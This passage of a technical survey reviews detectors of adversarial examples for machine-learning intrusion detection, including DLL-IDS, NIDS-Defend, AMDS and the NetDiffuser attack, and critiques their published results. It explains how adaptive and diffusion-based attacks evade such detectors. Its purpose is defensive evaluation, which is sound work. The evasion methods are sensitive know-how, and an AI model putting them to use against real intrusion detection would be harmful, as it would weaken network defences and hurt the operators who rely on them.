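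Flow C gets a very high estimate only because it is far from everything else. The estimator depends only on the ratios between distances, and Flow C's neighbours are all about equally far from it. An unaltered attack of a new kind could therefore be mistaken for a tampered one, as it can with reconstruction error.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to resemble flow B. A clean input lies on a surface with few dimensions, but an attack that can change every coordinate pushes it off that surface in any available direction. Its neighbours are then likely to come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. This reasoning is less certain for traffic because an attacker who sends packets can't change every feature independently.

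Ma and colleagues estimated LID in every layer of an image classifier, using random batches of 100 clean images, and trained a logistic regression on the estimates. It detected CW attacks on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.989, compared with 0.938 for density and uncertainty combined. The advantage partly carried over to unfamiliar attacks. A detector trained only on a one-step gradient attack similar to FGSM reached 0.933 against CW and 0.916 against the version of BIM that continues past the boundary. An uncertainty detector trained the same way reached only 0.027 on that BIM attack, far worse than guessing, because those examples produced more stable outputs than clean images did.

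### How DLL-IDS uses LID

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, applied LID to network traffic. Their system, DLL-IDS, also decides what to do with a flagged flow. They object to systems that treat every adversarial example as malicious, because attackers also alter harmless flows to set off alerts. DLL-IDS answers both questions about each flow separately:

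1. A neural network labels the flow benign or malicious, and the system records the values in its hidden layers.
2. The detector estimates the flow's LID in each layer from its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean flows.
3. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can, uses these estimates to decide whether the flow is adversarial.
4. If the flow passes, the neural network's label stands. If the detector flags it, a conventional machine-learning model classifies it again from its original features, and that label replaces the network's.

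The conventional model in DLL-IDS is label spreading, which MANDA's manifold test also uses. DLL-IDS uses it only to relabel examples that the LID detector flags as adversarial.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on NSL-KDD and on CICIDS2018, a later dataset from the institute that produced CICIDS2017. They trained on 120,000 NSL-KDD records and 1.5 million CICIDS2018 flows, and published results for denial-of-service attacks. The NSL-KDD network had five fully connected hidden layers. For CICIDS2018, they arranged each flow's 78 features in a nine-by-nine grid and used a convolutional network, a type common in image classification.

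Yuan and colleagues tested FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest boundary is and steps just across it. All four attacks had full access to the neural network but were not designed to evade the detector. On NSL-KDD, they left features such as the protocol unchanged. The researchers limited the size of each change but mention no rule for keeping related features consistent, so some altered flows may have been unrealistically easy to detect.

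The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the LID detector caught under different limits on how much the attack could change the input. The detector also flagged 3.1% of clean inputs on NSL-KDD and 3.7% on CICIDS2018.

| Attack | NSL-KDD: 5% limit | 10% | 20% | CICIDS2018: 5% limit | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.3% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 95.0% | 74.4% |
| BIM | 79.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
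| DeepFool | 83.2% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 82.6% | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| CW | 72.8% | 78.1% | 83.4% | 91.3% | 98.4% | 88.2% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger changes are easier to detect. This holds throughout their NSL-KDD results, but on CICIDS2018, BIM detection worsened steadily as the limit on the size of the changes rose. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, since another of their NSL-KDD experiments implies a rate of 11% for the same type of detector.

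The paper reports that LID did better than "Artifact" in nearly all cases, but the method it describes under that name is MANDA's boundary test. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about Feinman and colleagues' detector, and it omits the manifold test, the stronger half of MANDA.

Ma and colleagues trained their detector on randomly disturbed images as well as clean ones, but the training procedure for DLL-IDS includes no randomly disturbed samples. Its detector may therefore mistake ordinary congestion, which also disturbs packet timing, for an attack. The tests also didn't cover attackers who compute their examples on a surrogate network. This could matter in practice, because Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective against such examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

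Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have evaded LID detectors on images with carefully designed CW attacks. They suggest that their network is safer because its fully connected layers are smaller and closer to linear. They didn't test this with an attack aimed at the detector, and the argument doesn't cover the convolutional network they used on CICIDS2018.

### Does the replacement model resist the attack?

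Routing flagged flows to label spreading helps only if the attack that fooled the neural network doesn't fool label spreading too. Yuan and colleagues expect that it usually won't, partly because they observed that attacks made for neural networks often transfer poorly to conventional models. Like Wang and colleagues, they also expect altered flows to stay near their original class, where label spreading can recognise them. When they mapped clean and altered NSL-KDD flows to two dimensions with t-SNE, altered attacks did appear near unaltered ones.

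This seems to conflict with the LID detector, which relies on altered flows having unusual surroundings. But the detector measures distances in the hidden layers, while label spreading measures them between the original features, so a flow could stay close to other attacks in its features and still have unusual surroundings in the hidden layers.

The claim about conventional models in general is weak. Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both generated CW examples against a neural network and tried them on other models, using denial-of-service traffic from NSL-KDD:

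| Model | Yuan and colleagues: clean accuracy | Under CW | Wang and colleagues: clean accuracy | Under CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.5% | 30.0% | 89% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 89.4% | 38.9% | 89% | 25% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.7% | 56.9% | 91% | 51% |
| Decision tree | 85.0% | 60.9% | 84% | 73% |
| Naive Bayes | 87.2% | 83.1% | 87% | 26% |
| Label spreading | 94.3% | 77.8% | not tested | not tested |

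The attacks transferred well to several conventional models. Naive Bayes was the most resistant model in one experiment and nearly the least resistant in the other. So a defender can't assume that a model will resist an attack just because it isn't a neural network, or because it did so in one experiment.

The evidence for label spreading itself is better. MANDA's manifold test supports it indirectly, because the test could hardly have worked so well unless label spreading usually gave altered flows their original class. But none of these attacks targeted label spreading.

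Routing greatly improved accuracy. The table compares DLL-IDS with each of its two models on NSL-KDD. The attacks on the first two systems could change features by up to 10%. The label-spreading figures come from the separate transfer experiment, for which Yuan and colleagues don't state a limit on feature changes.

| Traffic | Neural network alone | DLL-IDS | Label spreading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
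| Clean | 92.1% | 91.8% | 94.3% |
| FGSM | 75.7% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| BIM | 67.3% | 86.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepFool | 32.3% | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| CW | 17.9% | 71.7% | 77.8% |

Label spreading alone appears to do about as well as the full DLL-IDS system, averaging 81.0% across the four attacks compared with 80.1%. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss this comparison. In DLL-IDS, a flow that has fooled the neural network gets the right label only if the detector catches it and label spreading then classifies it correctly. The network may still be worth keeping for larger and more complex datasets, where Yuan and colleagues consider conventional models difficult and expensive to use. They don't report label-spreading results for CICIDS2018, which would test this.

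On CICIDS2018, DLL-IDS raised accuracy under the CW attack from 17.1% to 63.7%, with little loss on clean traffic. It still missed 26.5% of the malicious flows under CW, and 46% of its alerts under DeepFool were false.

### Entropy in a transformed latent space

Density and LID detectors both rely on an altered flow having unusual surroundings. In 2025, Al-Fawa'reh and colleagues published a detector for attacks that stay on the manifold and imitate the training data. It applies an invertible transformation to a model's internal representations (its latent space) and uses changes in differential entropy to detect flows that don't follow the training distribution.

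Differential entropy measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. For a random vector $Z$ with density $p$, it is $h(Z) = -\int p(z)\ln p(z)\,dz$. A transformation $f$ is invertible if every output comes from exactly one input, so that no two flows with different latent vectors merge into one. It can still stretch or compress the space, and this changes the entropy:

$$h(f(Z)) = h(Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\lvert\det J_f(Z)\rvert\big],$$

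where $\det J_f$ is the factor by which $f$ expands a small volume around a point. If a latent value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its entropy is 0. Doubling every value spreads it between 0 and 2 and raises the entropy to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If a learned transformation doubled distances around clean flows but tripled them around altered ones, the entropy would rise by 0.69 for the clean flows and by 1.10 for the altered ones. A threshold between these values could separate the two groups.

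This example only illustrates the principle. The full paper by Al-Fawa'reh and colleagues requires a subscription, and the public abstract doesn't specify the transformation or how the detector calculates a score. Entropy describes a distribution, so a detector that judges single flows must either assign each flow a distribution or use a local quantity such as the expansion factor.

The claim about attacks on the manifold can apply only to some of them. If an altered flow has the same features as a real benign flow, it also has the same latent vector, and no transformation can separate the two. The detector could still catch a flow in a part of the manifold where clean traffic is rare, although unfamiliar clean traffic may lie there too.

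Al-Fawa'reh and colleagues tested the detector on KDD99 and on X-IIoTID, a dataset of traffic from industrial internet-of-things systems. The abstract reports better results than existing defences but gives no detection or false-positive rates and doesn't name the attacks. KDD99 is also a weak test. Yuan and colleagues chose NSL-KDD instead because KDD99 contains a huge number of redundant records, which can let a model score well by recognising near-copies of its training data.

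### What each detector needs

| Detector | Access to the intrusion model | Stored clean data | Adversarial examples for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Last hidden layer, with dropout running | Training examples of every class | Yes, to combine the measures |
| DLL-IDS | All hidden layers | A batch for LID and reference flows for label spreading | Yes |
| Latent-space entropy detector | A latent space, but the abstract doesn't specify which model's | Not stated | Not stated |
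| MANDA | Output probabilities only | Reference flows for label spreading | Yes, to combine the scores |

Artifact's density test could run alone with a threshold set on clean data, as each of MANDA's tests can, and would then need no adversarial examples. The LID detector in DLL-IDS computes one estimate per layer and must be trained to weigh them.

Detectors that need access to hidden layers can't be used with decision trees, which have none, or with many commercial products, which don't expose them. They also require extra work whenever the defender retrains the intrusion model, because the same flow then produces different hidden values. The defender has to recompute the reference data for Artifact and DLL-IDS and refit both detectors. MANDA's label-spreading model uses the original features, so it doesn't need to change, but the defender would still have to check its threshold against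 the new model's outputs.

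## When the attacker knows the detector: results from image classification and their reach

Most of the detection rates published for MANDA, Artifact and DLL-IDS come from attacks aimed at the intrusion model alone. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for changes to the input that get past both the detector and the intrusion model. Researchers have studied such attacks far more thoroughly for images than for network traffic, and the image detectors have mostly failed.

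### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Three train a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. Three use principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which they vary most. Two compare statistical distributions, and the other two check whether the label stays the same under dropout or blurring. Both of Artifact's measures, density and dropout uncertainty, were among the ten.

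The study considered three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

The table gives results for CW examples. Without a detector, the average $L_2$ change needed to fool the classifier was 2.05 on MNIST.

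| Detection method | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Succeeds every time, with an average change of 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | 98% accurate on MNIST | Succeeds every time, with an average change of 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines hidden layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, at 28% false positives | Evades it with a 34% larger change |
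| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Evades it on MNIST |
| Classifier limited to a few principal components | No separate result | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, at 37% false positives | Already fails |
| Statistical test on groups of images | Fails on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Already fails |
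| Density in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Evades it on MNIST, with an average change of 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with an average change of 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring | Corrects 80% of low-confidence examples | Evades it with no larger change |

Several detectors failed even against the unaware attacker because their designers had tested them on weak attacks. The network that examines hidden layers caught 99% of examples from FGSM and from JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential features, but it did much worse against CW. Density had a similar problem on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues had found that BIM usually lowered an image's density, but Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of CW examples had a higher density than the original image.

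Principal components detected ordinary attacks on MNIST because of the pixels along the edge of the image. Each digit is centred on a larger grid, so these pixels are almost always zero, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving them unchanged. Network data can contain similar giveaways. Preprocessing turns the protocol in an NSL-KDD record into several numbers that are each 0 or 1, so an attack that changes one of them to 0.1 produces a value no real record has. This giveaway also disappears when the attacker has to send packets, because preprocessing sets each of these numbers to 0 or 1.

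### One objective for both systems

The informed attacker adds the detector to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell_{\text{classifier}}(x') + \ell_{\text{detector}}(x')\big).$$

The classifier term penalises an input until it receives the wrong label, and the detector term penalises it until it no longer scores as suspicious. For the density detector, Carlini and Wagner set the detector penalty to zero once the image's density exceeded the median for the training images.

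The attack's success depends heavily on the exact form of the penalties. With the most obvious choice, the dropout detector still caught 60% of the examples, and a researcher who stopped there would have reported it as fairly robust. With a better choice, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. When attacker and defender each trained an extra-class detector on half of the MNIST training data, examples made against the attacker's detector fooled the defender's 98% of the time. The density attack worked equally well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data.

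Dropout held up best, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though still invisible to a person. This is mildly encouraging for MANDA's boundary test, which also relies on randomness. MANDA's manifold test is closer to the density detector, which Carlini and Wagner describe as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on hidden-layer values. The density detector was much harder to evade on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence for how a detector will do on another.

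### What a convincing test requires

Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers of new detectors:

- test against strong iterative attacks and don't rely on FGSM or JSMA;
- show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it;
- report true-positive and false-positive rates, including at least the true-positive rate at 1% false positives;
- use more datasets than MNIST;
- release their source code, which the designers of seven of the ten methods had not done.

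The evaluation of MANDA meets some of these standards. Wang and colleagues used the CW attack and two traffic datasets, but their strictest published threshold allowed 5% false positives, and they never attacked MANDA's two detection criteria together. Crecchi and colleagues left attacks on their image detector to future work.

A failed adaptive attack is evidence of robustness only if the researchers tried hard to make it succeed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to the defence.

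### Why good detection implies good classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered input is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems. His proof treats the detector and classifier as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust for a clean input $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly, without rejecting it, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $\epsilon$.

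Suppose that the system fails this standard for a share $\beta$ of inputs. Then anyone can use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and fails for at most $\beta$ of inputs when changes are limited to $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that input.
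3. If there is no such input, choose a label at random.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.10$ and an altered input $\hat x$ is at distance 0.05 from the clean input $x$. If the system accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within 0.10 of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, it searches all inputs within 0.05 of $\hat x$. These include $x$, which the system accepts, so the search always finds an accepted input. Any accepted input it finds is at most $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10$ from $x$, so its label is also correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

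The proof's two main conditions are that robustness holds for every change within $\epsilon$, including those that no known attack finds, and that the distance is a metric. A metric gives the same distance in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality).

The resulting classifier is far too slow to use because the search in step 2 is usually intractable, but it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power, so there is little reason to expect a slow classifier to be dramatically more robust than a fast one. If a detector's published results imply such a large gain in robustness, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the results are wrong.

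Tramèr applied this check to 14 image detectors. Where a paper gave separate error rates, he estimated the robust accuracy as at least

$$1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - R,$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses and $R$ is the classifier's error rate on clean inputs. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known at the time. Three of the twelve have already appeared here as models for traffic detectors or as sources of their assumptions:

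| Detector and dataset | Robust accuracy implied by the published results | Best classifier known, at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues), MNIST | At least 99% | 72% |
| Artifact (Feinman and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Noise and gradient test (Yu and colleagues), ImageNet | At least 7% | 5% |

Other gaps were much wider. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. The gaps arose mainly because most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and such tests are weak evidence of worst-case performance.

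The same calculation works for MANDA because Wang and colleagues' limit on each feature behaves like a metric, so two changes of up to 2.5% of a feature's range add up to at most 5%. On NSL-KDD, the intrusion model misclassified 9.36% of clean flows, and the combined detector missed 4.07% of CW examples at 5% false positives. If those figures held for every attack within the 5% limit, they would imply a classifier with about 82% accuracy under any change of up to 2.5%. The undefended model's accuracy fell to 77% under CW with changes of only 1%. A fair comparison would use a model retrained to resist attacks, which should do better than the undefended one. Without that comparison, the 82% figure is a reason to ask for tests with stronger attacks, but it does not show that the results are wrong.

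### What carries over to networks

An attacker who has to send working packets has less freedom than one who can set every pixel of an image. That leaves fewer ways to fool the classifier and the detector at once, and for some flows there may be none.

Network attackers usually get less feedback too, because they can't see the alerts. This protects against repeated probing but not necessarily against attacks transferred from another model, since the limited-knowledge attacks on images didn't use the output of the defender's detector. Those attacks did need training data similar to the defender's, and where the classifier and detector were separate models, the attacker also had the classifier. An outsider rarely has traffic recorded on the target's network, and a public dataset may be a poor substitute, although this matters less if the target runs a commercial product trained on general data.

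It helps the attacker that changes to network traffic don't have to be small. Carlini and Wagner credited the density detector with some effect on MNIST because evading it required changes that people could begin to see, but visibility doesn't matter for traffic. A detector that forces an attacker to double the delay between packets achieves nothing if the attack still works at that speed. The attacker may also abandon the original flow's statistics and imitate benign traffic, as the NetDiffuser attack tries to do.

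Tramèr's theorem also covers only part of the problem. It says nothing about changes larger than $\epsilon$, and many changes to traffic don't fit a metric because they work in only one direction. An attacker might be able to delay packets but not send them faster, or add padding but not shrink the contents. Consider two invented clean flows:

| Flow | Time between packets | Packet size |
|---|---|---|
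| Malicious | 0.10 seconds | 220 bytes |
| Benign | 0.12 seconds | 200 bytes |

Neither flow can turn into the other, since the malicious one would have to shrink its packets and the benign one would have to speed up. But delaying the malicious flow and padding the benign one can both produce the same flow, with 0.12 seconds between 220-byte packets. A detector could safely reject that flow as altered, but no classifier could determine which of the two it came from. So when changes can go only one way, detection can be easier than classification, and the theorem's proof fails. Tramèr notes a similar gap for attacks that place a patch on an image, because the usual measure of patch size violates the triangle inequality.

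This example shows only that the theorem doesn't rule out a robust traffic detector when the attacker's changes are one-way. It doesn't show that one exists, because real clean traffic is much more varied than two points. To find out whether a particular detector is robust, researchers have to attack it.

### NIDS-Defend and its informed attacker

Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod (2022), in *Defending The Defender*, a preprint without peer review, report that their detector withstands an attacker who knows about it. The detector, NIDS-Defend, has two layers:

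1. A statistical test compares each group of ten incoming records with a group of benign records. If the groups look similar, the incoming records go to the intrusion model.
2. If they differ, a classifier labels each record in the incoming group as benign, attack or adversarial. Only records labelled benign go on to the intrusion model.

The statistical test uses the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}(X_1,X_2) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{1i}) - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_{2j})\right).$$

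The test finds the function in a family $\mathcal F$ whose average differs most between the two groups. It then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, and flags the group if this probability is below 0.005.

Both layers come from earlier work on images, and both were among the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner had defeated. On images, the statistical test failed to detect CW examples even in groups of 100 on MNIST or 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Surprisingly, groups of ten were enough on NSL-KDD, probably because NIDS-Defend compares incoming traffic with benign traffic only. An altered attack may differ from benign records because it is still an attack. The test worked less well when Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod compared adversarial records with ordinary attacks, which fits this explanation. They also let JSMA change every feature, so some records may have contained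 impossible values.

The main experiments used two attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, that use only the intrusion model's output labels. They fooled the undefended model in 97.81% and 100% of cases, respectively. The statistical test flagged every group of Boundary examples and 95.94% of HopSkipJump groups. Tested separately, the classifier labelled 72.96% of Boundary examples and 81.52% of HopSkipJump examples adversarial. It labelled only 52.20% of CW examples adversarial and 27.63% benign.

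Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod's informed attacker knows about the defence but makes very little use of that knowledge. The attacker makes adversarial examples in the usual way and mixes them with ordinary benign and malicious records, without trying to lower the discrepancy or change the second layer's label. Adding ordinary malicious records probably makes the group easier to flag, since they also differ from benign traffic. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the adversarial examples themselves are those of a zero-knowledge attacker.

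Even this weak attack exposed problems with the statistical test. For mixed traffic, the paper reports a true-positive rate of 64.56%, a false-positive rate of 19.26%, a true-negative rate of 12.56% and a false-negative rate of 3.60%. These figures are probably shares of all the groups tested, because all four add up to almost exactly 100%. If they were rates in the usual sense, the true-positive and false-negative rates alone would add up to 100%. If they are shares, the test flagged about 95% of the groups containing adversarial examples, but also about 61% of the clean groups. So many false alarms would be expected if the test reacts to ordinary attacks.

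The classifier then labelled 23.83% of the adversarial examples in flagged groups as benign. Including those in groups that the first layer missed, roughly 28% of adversarial examples would reach the intrusion model they were designed to fool. The paper doesn't report how many clean records the classifier rejected, but the classifier's overall accuracy on the three classes was only 72%.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

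Olukola and Rahimi (2026) tested AMDS, a network detector, against attackers who knew its full design. AMDS runs six classifiers and combines their uncertainty, their disagreement, and the flow's distance from benign traffic. Under the stronger of two adaptive attacks on CICIDS2018, AMDS was 94.4% accurate and the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the detector works. It flagged only 3.1% of the inputs in that experiment, and the six classifiers were slightly more accurate without AMDS, at 95.8%, so the attack mostly failed to fool them. The detection results are also hard to reconcile. AMDS flagged 2.4% of FGSM examples in the same set of tests, although Olukola and Rahimi report an AUC of 0.943 against FGSM and set the threshold for 10% false positives. A detector that catches so few examples at a 10% false-positive rate can't have an AUC above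 about 0.90, even if it catches every example at higher rates. One possible cause of the mismatch is a shortcut that lets flows skip the detector when the classifiers are confident and agree.

Neither adaptive attack lowered the detector's suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that fooling the classifiers may conflict with lowering all three signals. But the weaker attack searched in random directions, and the stronger one started from FGSM examples and only approximated the gradient, so both may have failed because they searched badly. A much cruder attack, which shifted every feature by 5% of its standard deviation and used no knowledge of the system, reduced AMDS's accuracy to 55.2%. This supports the second explanation, because a fully informed attacker could always use the same shift, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. Olukola and Rahimi also caution that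 two attacks don't amount to a guarantee.

Alatawi tested the three-label system only on transferred examples, which targeted neither its classifier nor its adversarial label. The same eight attack methods generated both the training and the test examples. Alatawi therefore claims robustness only to transferred attacks and to changes in feature space. On MNIST, a detector that also used an extra label caught 98.5% of unseen CW examples but failed every time against an attacker who took the label into account. The low evasion rate under transfer is therefore weak evidence of how Alatawi's system would perform against an informed attacker.

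## NetDiffuser: adversarial flows generated to resemble real data

NetDiffuser, which Kumar and colleagues published in March 2026, generates adversarial flows that resemble real traffic, so that a detector looking for unusual inputs is less likely to flag them. Unlike an adaptive attack, it doesn't target a particular detector. The attacker needs full access to the intrusion model but no knowledge of the detector.

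### Adversarial examples that look natural

Kumar and colleagues call these flows natural adversarial examples, meaning inputs that fool the model while staying close to the distribution of real data. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses a similar term for an image that lies on the manifold of natural images, close to the original, but receives a different label. The model may have misclassified the image, or the image may really belong to another class, in which case the new label is correct.

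Meng and Chen excluded natural errors from MagNet's definition of an adversarial example, partly because finding them would require people to collect and label many natural images. A generative model reduces that work by producing realistic candidates automatically.

Research on images had already cast doubt on Artifact's assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that examples built to stay approximately on the manifold fooled classifiers more often than examples off it did. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) notes that defences based on this assumption have a poor record.

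### How NetDiffuser builds a flow

NetDiffuser first decides which features the attack may change. It calculates the correlation $r_{ij}$ between every pair of features and converts it to a distance:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{2(1-r_{ij})} .$$

A clustering algorithm then groups features that are close together. The attack may change only the features left outside the groups, which Kumar and colleagues treat as relatively independent. For example, the mean and maximum time between packets fall into a group because both are calculated from the same intervals, while the minimum packet length stays outside. The procedure selected 16 of 39 features on UNSW-NB15, 30 of 77 on CICIDS2017 and 27 of 78 on CICDDoS2019.

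The distance formula treats features that move in opposite directions as independent. It gives a distance of 0 for two features that always rise together, 1.41 for two unrelated features, and 2 for two that always move in opposite directions. A flow's packet rate falls as the time between packets rises, so this method could classify these two features as independent even though one largely determines the other.

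The attack then works as follows:

1. Take a real flow and repeatedly add a little random noise, until the result looks like pure noise.
2. Use a trained diffusion model to remove a little of the noise.
3. Change the permitted features so that the intrusion model moves towards the wrong label. This step can use FGSM, PGD or ACG, a related attack that chooses its directions by the conjugate gradient method.
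4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the diffusion model has removed all the noise.

Each return to step 2 pulls the altered flow back towards the distribution of real traffic. Training the diffusion model took 18 to 53 minutes. Generating 2,000 flows took about half a minute with FGSM and up to 23 minutes with ACG, so computing time is unlikely to deter an attacker who can prepare in advance. Kumar and colleagues trained the intrusion model and the diffusion model on separate halves of the same dataset, and an attacker may find it harder to get data so similar to the defender's.

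NetDiffuser adapts *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a method for images that has two safeguards missing from NetDiffuser's published algorithm. *AdvDiffuser* ties the size of each adversarial change to the amount of noise at that step, so the last changes are very small. It also identifies the main object in the image and keeps it close to the original. NetDiffuser limits which features the attack may change, but this doesn't replace those safeguards, because the diffusion model in step 2 regenerates every feature, including those that step 3 leaves alone. *SD-NAE*, another image method, adjusts the class description given to the image generator instead of altering the image during generation.

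NetDiffuser most directly undermines Artifact's density test, which relies on adversarial examples having few known flows around them. A reconstruction test should be less effective for the same reason, although Kumar and colleagues didn't try one. MANDA's manifold test should be harder to defeat, because an altered attack has to resemble benign traffic specifically, not just real traffic in general, and no step of NetDiffuser is designed to make it do so.

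Adversarial purification can use the same process of adding and removing noise. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) tested this on UNSW-NB15, where the intrusion model's accuracy after purification was 81.3% against DeepFool but only 73.9% against CW. The best amount of noise depended on the size of the attacker's change, which a defender wouldn't know. Purification may have less effect on NetDiffuser's flows because they have already been through many rounds of noise removal, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this either.

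### What happened to Artifact and MANDA

Kumar and colleagues used three datasets. UNSW-NB15 combines realistic background traffic with nine categories of synthetic attack. They drew a balanced sample of 60,000 flows from CICIDS2017 and one of a million flows from CICDDoS2019, which contains distributed denial-of-service attacks. The intrusion models classified traffic only as benign or malicious.

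The table gives each detector's AUC when the intrusion model was a neural network with one hidden layer. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary attack and the second is for its diffusion version.

| Dataset | Attack | Artifact: AUC | MANDA: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 0.9985 → 0.5021 | 0.9181 → 0.7579 |
| UNSW-NB15 | PGD | 0.9996 → 0.4770 | 0.9165 → 0.7578 |
| UNSW-NB15 | ACG | 0.9553 → 0.4656 | 0.9040 → 0.7203 |
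| CICIDS2017 | FGSM | 0.9902 → 0.5254 | 0.8898 → 0.8579 |
| CICIDS2017 | PGD | 0.9945 → 0.5373 | 0.8991 → 0.8556 |
| CICIDS2017 | ACG | 0.9980 → 0.5259 | 0.9393 → 0.8866 |
| CICDDoS2019 | FGSM | 0.9410 → 0.6324 | 0.9928 → 0.9221 |
| CICDDoS2019 | PGD | 0.9155 → 0.6662 | 0.9913 → 0.9347 |
| CICDDoS2019 | ACG | 0.9666 → 0.6520 | 0.9912 → 0.9717 |

Artifact's performance fell from excellent to roughly chance level on two of the three datasets. Two of its scores on UNSW-NB15 are below 0.5, so it tended to rate the generated flows as slightly less suspicious than clean ones. MANDA's performance fell much less, as expected from how its manifold test works. The results are for MANDA as a whole, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the manifold test and how much from the boundary test.

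Kumar and colleagues tested MANDA on three more networks, which gives 36 comparisons between an ordinary attack and its diffusion version. The AUC fell by 0.13 on average. The largest fall was 0.267, for PGD against a five-layer network on UNSW-NB15. The smallest falls were about 0.02, and in one case, FGSM against a two-layer convolutional network on CICDDoS2019, the AUC rose from 0.9976 to 0.9988.

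The paper's abstract overstates these results. According to the abstract, NetDiffuser lowers detection performance by "at least 0.267" and in some cases by 0.534, but the conclusion gives these figures as the largest falls for MANDA and Artifact respectively. The 0.534 figure is also too high for a like-for-like comparison, since the largest such fall in the published results is 0.523, for PGD on UNSW-NB15. It may mix two attacks, because it is exactly the difference between Artifact's AUC against ordinary PGD and its AUC against the diffusion version of ACG.

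It is also unclear how much the diffusion model itself contributed. The ordinary attacks could change each feature by up to 0.3, and Kumar and colleagues don't mention limiting them to the weakly correlated features. The diffusion versions therefore seem to differ from the ordinary attacks both in changing fewer features directly and in using the diffusion model. Testing FGSM on only the weakly correlated features, without diffusion, would have separated these effects.

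Part of the loss in detection may come from how the detectors were trained. Both use adversarial examples to learn how to weight their scores, and Kumar and colleagues don't report which attack produced those examples. If they came from ordinary attacks, retraining the detectors on NetDiffuser's flows might recover some of the loss.

### Why Artifact did better on ordinary attacks

Before diffusion was added, Artifact outperformed MANDA against every attack on UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. MANDA did better only on CICDDoS2019. Wang and colleagues, however, had reported that MANDA outperformed Artifact on CICIDS2017.

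Kumar and colleagues note that they used the same network architecture, and suggest that the detectors are sensitive to preprocessing, implementation and data handling. That is plausible, since neither version of the MANDA paper gives all the settings needed to reproduce it. But the experiments also differed in that Wang and colleagues' CICIDS2017 model identified the type of attack, whereas Kumar and colleagues' model had only two classes.

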